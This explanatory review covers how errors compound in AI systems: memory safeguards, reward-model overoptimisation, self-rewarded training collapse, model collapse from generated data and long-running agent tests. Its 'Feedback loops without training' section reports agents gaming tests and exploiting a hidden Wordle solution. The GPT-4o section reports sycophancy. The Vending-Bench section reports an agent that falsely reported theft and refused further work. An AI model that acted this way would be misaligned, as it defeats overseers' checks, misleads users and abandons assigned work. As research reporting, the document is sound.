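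The links may not fully explain the better scores. The agent with links was also told to question doubtful lessons, and it did better than the agent without links even in runs where it opened no source. More importantly, the researchers built each memory once, from runs made without memory, and never updated it. Their results show that agents can use lessons well, but errors made while using those lessons never entered memory, so the test could not show errors accumulating.

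### Outcome checks, sources and deletion

Whether a memory helps or harms depends largely on what checks can catch bad entries. One safeguard is to check outcomes before storing anything. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate on WebShop rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent when GPT-5.5 assessed new rules before they entered memory. That was still below the 50.7 per cent Qwen3-Coder-Next achieved with stored runs and no rules.

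Storing only successes would be too crude a way to keep errors out of memory. On two benchmarks, Lee and colleagues found that lessons from failed runs alone were more useful than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both worked best. But when agents had the lessons without the runs behind them, lessons from failures also caused the most new failures. This is a good reason to store lessons together with the runs they came from.

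Another safeguard is to keep checking entries after they are stored. ReMe, a memory system by Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), updates or removes entries according to how useful they later prove to be. With ReMe, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 did better than the 14-billion-parameter version without memory. ReMe also changes how the agent writes and retrieves its memories, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from deletion. Deletion isn't always necessary, since WikiTrace never removes a lesson and leaves the agent to settle contradictions.

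A link to the source helps catch errors in a stored record only if the source is right and still applies. A record that says a branch is unprotected may match its source exactly and still be out of date, which only checking the repository will reveal. An error in every version of a record is just as hard to find from the memory alone. When Jiang and colleagues asked a model to diagnose its own memory without telling it whether its answers were right, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases with a planted distortion.

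## When reinforcement learning rewards the model's own errors

Errors can also enter a model's weights through training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and an update to the weights makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely and answers like the poorly rated ones less likely. The updated model then answers the next prompts, and the cycle repeats. The scorer may be a program that checks results, a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or the model itself.

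If the scorer overrates some kind of answer, repeated training makes that kind more common. Suppose a scorer mistakes invented references for careful research, and one answer in ten contains them. If each round of training doubles the odds of such an answer, its share rises from 10 to 18 per cent after one round, 78 per cent after five and 99 per cent after ten. The scorer's mistake stays the same but affects more of the answers. The feedback gain is about 1.8 in the first round and falls toward 1 as fewer answers without invented references remain.

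### Pushing too hard on a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained heavily to score well with an imperfect reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained a GPT-3 model to score well with the smaller ones. They used the gold model's score to check whether the answers had really improved.

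The researchers tracked how far training had moved the model with the KL divergence, a measure of how much its probabilities for different answers differ from those it started with. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed the curve

R = d(α − β·log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.4, it rises from 0 to about 1.8 at d = 4.5, is back at 0 when d reaches 12.2, and then becomes negative. By then the answers are worse than before training, although the smaller reward model rates them higher than ever.

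Random errors in the small reward model would not normally produce this fall. If its score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, optimizing harder would still raise the gold score, though by less than the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise has an unusual distribution or something else is wrong with the reward model. It may, for example, overrate certain kinds of answer that become common only after a lot of training.

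The gold score also rose and then fell in best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the reward model rates highest. The curve was slightly different, but the score still declined once n was large enough. This procedure never feeds the model's outputs back into it, so over-optimisation doesn't require feedback. Strong selection by a flawed scorer is enough to cause it, and repeated training is one way to select that strongly.

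These experiments used models now several generations old. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better supported than this exact formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the best possible improvement grows with

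√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence and M the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from. Optimising beyond a K of roughly log M brings no further improvement and risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons about doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data raises the attainable improvement by only about 40 per cent.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the peak gold score grew about as slowly as predicted, even when noise had changed a third of the preference labels. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't confirm the relation for reinforcement learning itself.

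### When the reward is the model's own majority answer

A learned reward model usually stays fixed while training changes the model it scores. If the model supplies its own rewards, the scorer changes too. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each maths problem and rewarded those that matched the most common answer. They gave the model no correct answers. The method relies on correct answers agreeing more often than wrong ones.

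At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on separate competition problems. On two of the three training sets, peak accuracy was about the same as when the model was rewarded for correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which contains 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model rewarded for correct answers kept improving. The majority-vote reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Since all its answers agreed, they earned the highest possible reward.

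*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with five self-generated rewards. In training runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding agreement caused a gradual decline. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token produced repetition.

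Their explanation is that each update makes the most common answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. If the majority answer never changes, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct. In a related test, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using its own certainty as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong.

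Other work from 2026 also found that self-generated rewards fail in long runs. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model eventually failed except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable only with majority voting on maths. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that confidence-based rewards improved results on programming tasks early on, but that longer training risked reinforcing incorrect solutions.

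A collapse on maths doesn't always destroy a model's other abilities. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that had collapsed under majority voting did about as well as before on programming and general-knowledge tests. They put a wrong but consistent answer in the final answer box, though their reasoning stayed largely orderly. This failure is milder than the nearly random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

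### Why wrong votes can do little harm at first

This training can succeed early on even though wrong majorities reinforce themselves. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes the early success to the way each update combines changes from a whole batch of problems. A problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in its answers, so a wrong reward on one problem has little effect by itself. Wrong rewards do harm if they push the weights in the same direction.

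To test this, the researchers calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They then scored how closely the direction of each update matched that of the update from correct rewards. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they are partly opposite.

| Source of the wrong rewards | Share of wrong rewards | Agreement with the correct update |
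|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random changes | 20% | 1.01 |
| Changes that depend on answer length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Random changes | 31% | 1.04 |
| Changes that depend on answer length | 31% | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. Random mistakes left the update's direction intact even when almost a third of the rewards were wrong, but mistakes that followed a common rule misdirected it. The errors from majority voting behaved like random ones and did not stop a model from improving on other problems. After 20 training steps on majority votes, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong before.

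These results apply to early training, before any collapse. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined closely, the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. After 20 steps, training on correct answers had raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a maths benchmark from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent, while training on majority votes had raised it to only 77.2 per cent. The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw is an extreme case of a shared error, since the model gave the same wrong answer to almost every problem. It is still unclear how a run gets from scattered errors to a shared one.

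### Losing variety and losing correctness

Training can also leave a model with too few different answers to learn from. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and a model with almost none writes nearly the same answer every time. During reinforcement learning, entropy often drops steeply, which researchers call entropy collapse. According to *LightReasoner* (2025), Cui and others found in 2025 that this tends to happen early unless developers prevent it, and that performance then stops improving. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) gives the relation they fitted between performance R and entropy H:

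R = −a·exp(H) + b

With the made-up values a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, a model scores 43 per cent at an entropy of 1 and 54 per cent at 0.5. Its score peaks at 60 per cent, when entropy is zero. On this account, training raises accuracy by reducing the variety of answers until none is left. Each update depends on the differences between scores, so if all the answers to a problem are the same, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem.

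The formula predicts that improvement will stop, not that accuracy will fall. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the resulting model solved 71.0 per cent of the problems on a maths benchmark. The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues produced nearly random text, which has high entropy, and its answers were worthless. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that lower entropy improves performance in some studies and harms it in others, so entropy is a poor indicator of whether a model's answers are right.

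Less variety can still be harmful. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models with the most severe entropy collapse, or loss of variety, were also the worst calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy least well. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, in mathematical reasoning, developers can slow the loss of entropy by adjusting how much a single update may change a token's probability. This keeps alternatives available but doesn't correct a scorer that gives higher scores to the wrong ones.

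### Feedback loops without training

A model can pursue a flawed score even if its weights never change. Suppose a coding agent has written a correct program, but one of the tests expects the wrong result. The agent sees the failure and revises the program until the test passes, which makes the program wrong. *COBALT* (2026) calls this in-context reward hacking, a term it attributes to 2024 work by McKee-Reid, Pan and others. The paper tested models with incorrect tests that they could not edit, and found that even the latest models often changed their code to pass them.

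*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested whether one such exploit leads to more. Models played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a memory that carried over between games and the solution hidden where they could find it. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never did.

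The result has simpler explanations than hacking being "addictive", as the researchers call it. A model that has found the solution once can look in the same place in the next game, and some runs may have been more prone to cheating from the start. To test whether the earlier cheating itself made a difference, the researchers would have to tell a model where the solution is without letting it cheat first.

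### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a flawed reward affected ChatGPT. An update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

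OpenAI's tests before the launch generally gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the model anyway, because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used to train the model. If those ratings favoured flattery, the trial was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy.

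The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

This was one pass through the loop, from users' ratings to the model's weights and back to users. OpenAI doesn't report that sycophancy grew from one update to the next. That would have required training a successor partly on ratings of the sycophantic version, and the company withdrew the update within days. The case shows how a scoring error can get past a developer's checks, but not how fast the error would have grown if nobody had stepped in.

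### Rewards from exact checkers

Many problems have answers that a program can check exactly. It can compare a maths answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or verify every step of a proof. He et al. argue that rewards based on these checks avoid the weakness of self-generated rewards, because a checker does not become less reliable as the model changes. They credit training on checked answers with much of the progress of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 models. The comparison on DAPO supports their argument, since the model trained on correct answers kept improving after the one trained on majority votes had collapsed.

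An imperfect check can still work as a training reward if checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, then judge their own solutions. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they recovered, and true performance kept rising. The accuracy of a version of Qwen3-1.7B already trained to follow instructions rose from above 60 per cent to above 80 per cent. The task is a small puzzle, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

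A checker catches only the errors it tests for, so training will reward a program that passes its tests but fails on a case they don't cover. Training can also become unstable even when the scores are correct. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a run with verifiable rewards whose score on a maths benchmark fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. The model's responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent.

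The researchers suggest that this failure sustained itself. When nearly all answers to a problem fail, their scores are equal, so training gets almost no signal that would help the model recover. The model's quality collapsed even though the scorer did not reward errors. This happened in one run of one method, and the models trained with the other methods in the comparison still worked at the end.

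### Ways to stop the loop

Developers can stop training before the score and the true quality diverge. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several separate tests, so having the correct answers to 1 per cent of the training problems was enough to find a good stopping point. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

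Another option is to break the loop by preventing the scorer from changing with the model. Shafayat and colleagues stored majority votes from the original model and used them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as it did with votes updated during training. However, Wilson and colleagues found that partway through training, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the improvement that correct answers would have produced. Fixed labels may therefore give the model less to learn from.

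Whether training collapses also depends on the choice of problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in three passes through the data when they trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. They could select these problems without knowing the answers, by choosing those on which the model's votes agreed most. In experiments by He and colleagues, runs on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. On a small set, the model soon gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem, so its attempts all get the same score and the updates largely stop.

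This held even when the votes were almost all wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always incorrect and trained the model on its own votes. After 100 steps, its majority answer was wrong on all 32, but the model had improved on two separate sets of competition problems.

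## What happens when models are trained on model-generated text

Developers also train models to imitate generated text, without using a reward. The new model learns the old model's mistakes along with everything else, and it may then write the training text for the next model.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, the models lose the rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, their output barely resembles that data and often varies much less.

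### Fitting the same curve again and again

The simplest example starts with a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has a mean (its centre) and a variance (its spread). Each round draws M numbers from the current curve, estimates the mean and variance from them, and discards the numbers. The estimates define the curve for the next round, so each new curve is a model trained only on the output of the one before.

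The maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable, measures spread around the sample's own mean. A sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimated variance comes out too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/M. After n generations,

expected variance = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ × original variance

With M = 100, 99 per cent of the variance remains after one generation and 37 per cent after 100. With M = 10,000, 99 per cent remains after 100 generations.

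A standard correction, dividing by M − 1 instead of M, keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, because the changes multiply. A variance that rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent ends at 99 per cent of its original value. With M = 100, about half of all chains have lost 64 per cent or more of their variance after 100 generations, while a few have far more than they started with, which keeps the average constant. Suresh and colleagues find that the spread vanishes after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each.

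### Why rare cases disappear first

If the bell curve is replaced with a list of words, and each model uses a word as often as it occurred in the previous model's output, a word missing from one sample gets a probability of zero and can never return. The chance that a word is missing is about 37 per cent if it should occur once in a sample on average, and about one in 22,000 if it should occur ten times.

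Nothing in this process favours common words, and a word's expected frequency never changes. Frequencies drift up and down by chance, and rare words start closer to zero. By Suresh and colleagues' calculation, a word that occurs λ times in the original data survives k generations with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−λ/k)

A word that occurs 10 times has at least a 10 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations, and a word that occurs 1,000 times has a more than 99.99 per cent chance. The same applies to unusual facts or ways of speaking, and Shumailov and colleagues point out that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups.

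### A language model trained on its own articles

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, using wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each position, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on separate real text from 115 to 34.

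The researchers then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the result. They repeated this up to the ninth generation. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points, from 34 to between about 54 and 62. That is still far better than the 115 measured before any fine-tuning, so the models had learned part of the task from the generated text.

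Shumailov and colleagues saw only "minor degradation" when they included a random 10 per cent of the original text in each generation's training data. These models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

The models' writing may have deteriorated more than their perplexity scores indicate. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with garbled but recognisable claims about churches. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

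The researchers also used the first model to measure how probable the later generations' output was. A growing share of it was text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which fits a loss of rare cases. But the later models also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated.

The models generated text with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each point. This probably sped up the narrowing, because the articles would have contained fewer unusual passages than randomly sampled ones. The output was also repetitive, but when the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity doubled, so repetition wasn't the main cause of the decline.

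### Replacing old data or adding to it

In these chains, each generation's text replaces the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what changes if developers keep all the earlier data and add the generated data to it.

They analyse linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T examples whose answers contain random noise. It then generates new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. If each set of answers replaces the last, the expected error after n generations is

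error = n · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved this. Every generation adds the same amount of error and none of it goes away, as in the feedback equation with a gain of exactly 1. If each model instead learns from all the sets so far, the error is

error = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the chain, because each generation adds less error than the last. The second model trains on two datasets, one of them new, so the new noise shifts its weights half as far as the first generation's noise did. Error depends on the square of that shift, so the new set adds a quarter as much error. By the tenth generation, the newest set is a tenth of the data and adds a hundredth of the first generation's error.

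When training data accumulates across generations, the noise in the first set stays in every later model at full strength, because each model passes it on through the answers it generates. The gain is still 1, but each generation adds less new error than the one before.

An accumulating dataset also grows, and more data usually helps. To separate the two effects, the researchers worked out a third case, in which each dataset is as large as in accumulation but comes entirely from the latest model. This table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's:

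| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Larger datasets remove most of the error over 100 generations, but the error has an upper limit only if the old data is kept. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that another group derived the same kind of sum at about the same time.

They then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. The table gives the loss on separate stories from the collection. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 1.82 means a perplexity of about 6.

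| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced | Tenth, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, writing at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2, 12 million parameters | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not tested |
| Llama-2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

With replacement, every model got worse, but the decline of the GPT-2 model in the first row slowed after the fourth generation. Its loss rose by 0.19 per generation up to that point and by 0.09 per generation afterward. At the lower temperature, the GPT-2 model's quality collapsed by any standard. It ended with a perplexity of about 19,000, having lost nearly all ability to predict a real story.

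With accumulation, the loss fell slightly, perhaps because later models had more text and therefore more training steps. But the test ran for only four generations, and accumulation worked less well with images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, error still rose with each generation under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

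### How much generated text does harm?

Dohmatob and colleagues are more pessimistic. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which criticises the alarm over model collapse, quotes them as writing that collapse "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data" unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues prove that a synthetic share as small as 0.1 per cent can halt improvement.

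A simple average shows how such a small share could matter. If 0.1 per cent of the examples come from a source whose average is wrong by 1 unit, the estimated average is wrong by 0.001 however many examples there are. If single examples typically vary by 1 unit, chance also causes an error of about 0.001 with a million examples. The contamination hardly matters when there are far fewer examples than that, but once there are far more, adding examples brings almost no improvement.

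This result is consistent with the ceiling on error under accumulation, because it shows an end to improvement rather than a decline. In the regression example, ten accumulated sets leave the error at 1.55 times its initial level. If all ten sets had been real, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of its initial level. Accumulating generated data keeps error from growing without limit, but it gives up most of the improvement that the same amount of real data could have provided.

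In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied a case between replacement and full accumulation. Data accumulates, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size, because computing budgets don't grow forever. They tested this on normal distributions, two other statistical models, small language models trained on TinyStories, and Google's Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions. In all five settings, the error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement. It typically levelled off, probably because each model's output makes up a shrinking share of the growing pool.

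When a normal distribution is refitted each generation to all the data accumulated so far, with 100 new numbers added each time, its expected variance settles at 98 per cent of the original. If each generation's numbers instead replace the previous ones, a typical chain loses almost two thirds of its variance within 100 generations.

Kazdan and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma on different mixtures of real and generated text to test whether the number of real examples or their share matters more, and found that both mattered. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a small amount of generated text improved the model. With more real examples, generated text almost always made it worse, and removing all of it sometimes helped more than doubling the real data. They filtered the generated text only for length, so better text might have done less harm.

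The studies of accumulation by Gerstgrasser, Kazdan, Schaeffer and their colleagues share several authors, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another. Some of the guarantees hold only if the rate at which AI systems generate data grows no faster than linearly.

### Eight meanings of model collapse

Part of the dispute is about words. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, which some papers use without stating them:

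| Definition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss | Average error on real data rises rapidly and severely |
| Any loss | Error is higher than it would be with real data alone |
| Divergence | Error grows without limit over the generations |
| Vanishing variety | Outputs become nearly identical |
| Changed scaling | More data no longer reduces error as it does with real data |
| Lost or blended groups | Whole clusters of real data disappear or merge |
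| Lost tails | Rare cases disappear |
| Invented data | Models produce things that real data would not contain |

Whether a curve shows collapse therefore depends on the definition. In one study of image generators, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The study called this collapse, in effect counting any loss of quality. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who used the term to mean divergence, cited the same plot as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

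Shumailov and colleagues' proof for the normal distribution has a similar problem. It shows that the average squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the fitted mean drifts away from its starting point, not because the variance vanishes. But Suresh and colleagues show that the mean settles at some value in every chain, because its steps shrink along with the variance. The average across chains grows only because a few increasingly rare chains drift very far. A typical chain ends with almost no spread, at a finite distance from the original distribution.

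Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the OPT-125m experiment doesn't show collapse, whether defined as divergence, blended groups or lost tails. In the study's 2023 version, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. They accept that the later models invented data. Their point about divergence is fair, at least over nine generations, but their point about tails is weaker. The first model assigned increasingly high probability to the later models' output, as one would expect if rare cases were disappearing.

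They also estimate how long total collapse would take. In the word example, the expected number of generations until only one word is left is proportional to the sample size times the entropy, or variety, of the original data. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing that collapse had begun.

This estimate assumes that each model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly, so sampling is the only source of error. Real models also make errors because they can't represent the data exactly and because training is imperfect. The small GPT-2 model got clearly worse within four generations, even though each generation trained on hundreds of millions of tokens. Rare words also disappear long before only one word is left.

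Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose rare cases, though they say it is unclear how many and how quickly. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error while real data remains in the mix and datasets grow and improve.

### Checking generated text before training on it

In the cases described so far, each model was trained on the previous model's unchecked output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that scaling up with synthesised data requires verification.

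Suppose that a model learns to give wrong answers as often as its training data does, and that each round of training also spoils 5 per cent of the answers that would have been right. Without a check, 40 per cent of answers are wrong after ten generations and 92 per cent after fifty. If a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, the gain (the factor by which one generation's error rate carries over to the next) falls from nearly 1 to about 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, as long as errors are rare. The share of wrong answers then settles at 5.6 per cent, because the checker keeps most of the generator's errors out of the next generation's training data, even though the generator itself has not improved.

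As with self-correction, the check has to add information that the generator lacks. If the checker accepts a kind of error as readily as a right answer, the gain for that error stays close to 1. If it accepts the error more readily than a right answer, training makes that error more common, as with a flawed reward.

Checking answers for correctness can also speed up the loss of rare cases. If a checker accepts 90 per cent of ordinary right answers but only half of the unusual ones, unusual answers fall from 10 per cent of right answers to 0.6 per cent in five generations. The model then learns fewer ways to solve a problem, even if every accepted answer is right.

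An average score can hide such losses. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct's individual skills on school maths problems after training on accumulated synthetic data. The model's strong skills could improve further, while weakly supported ones got worse. The researchers call this a "polarization of competence".

Another approach is to change only some of the tokens in human-written text. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) proposes this method after confirming that language models get worse as the synthetic share of their pre-training data rises. The researchers prove that the method keeps error below a fixed limit. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof assumes the number of edits falls steeply from one generation to the next, so that every model trains mostly on real data.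 When GPT-2 was trained on an actual dataset, the share of edits fell only slightly. The method improved models in the paper's experiments, but the proof doesn't explain why it would keep working over many generations.

### How developers use generated text

Some recent methods for producing training text start from human material. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), researchers had models rephrase pages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and mixed the results with original web pages. They present this as their answer to model collapse, since no model trains only on generated text and none of the text comes from repeatedly sampling the same prompt.

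Rephrasing differs from the chains in the experiments because each page's content comes from a source outside the model. A rare fact on the source page can survive even if the model would never have produced it unprompted. Rephrasing can still distort facts, as repeated translation does, and mixing in the originals doesn't remove the distorted copies. The design makes a long chain of copying less likely, but measuring how much is lost requires a test over several generations.

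NVIDIA uses synthetic personas (invented profiles of people) in training its Nemotron models, according to a June 2026 company note cited in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). The company describes one set as aligned to real-world distributions. Matching the real population should keep unusual kinds of people in the prompts, but the model that writes the text may still make them all sound alike.

Developers have less control over generated text that reaches them through the web. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the company's models were producing about 100 billion words a day. That is more than 36 trillion words a year, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Much of that output goes to individual users and never appears on a public page, so the comparison is weak evidence of what share of the web is generated.

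Schaeffer and colleagues say it is unclear whether the human-written share of available data will fall toward zero. They add that the leading laboratories have already collected large amounts of human text from before generated text became common, and can keep using it. That text preserves the rare cases people had written about by then, but it contains nothing about later events. Shumailov and colleagues therefore argue that developers need a continuing supply of new human text as well as the old.

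## What long-running agents have done in practice

An agent that works for weeks relies on its context, its notes and the files or accounts it has changed. An error that disappears from one can come back from another. Tests of whole runs show the combined effect of all three, but make it harder to tell which one caused a problem.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests language models on running a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 in cash and paying a daily fee of $2. The agent finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and tells a second agent to restock the machine. It reads only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but can store notes outside the context. Each part of the job is simple, and the work is much the same on day 100 as on day 10, so a decline in performance is less likely to come from harder tasks. Each model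 had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844. But Sonnet made a profit in only three of its five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. The other models' results also varied widely from run to run.

The failures usually began with a small misunderstanding about delivery dates. When a supplier's email gave an expected date, the agent assumed on that morning that the goods had arrived and told the second agent to restock the machine. The goods came later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours.

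In Sonnet's shortest run, the model instead concluded that the system had failed and declared the business closed. When its account kept being charged the $2 fee, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. It then refused to do anything more, although it still had nearly all its money. The task had not become harder, but the model's first false belief led to others. Because it thought the business was closed, it mistook an ordinary fee for theft. In the Pokémon game, by contrast, one false belief led mainly to useless actions.

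The worst run by o3-mini also began with goods that had not arrived. The model later started writing its tool calls as plain text, which the software could not execute, and continued doing so for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. This looks like self-conditioning, since the model's recent history was full of these malformed calls, but confirming it would require a rerun with those calls removed from the history.

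Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early in one run, but more than 800 messages later it found that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, so it tried again and resumed sales. Backlund and Petersson say such recoveries are rare but give no rate. They chose the excerpts to illustrate how runs go wrong, so the most dramatic ones don't show what a typical failure looks like.

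### Did a full context cause the breakdowns?

Once an agent's history reached 30,000 tokens, its context stopped growing. If length caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped while the context was still filling up. For most models they stopped later:

| Model | Context full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
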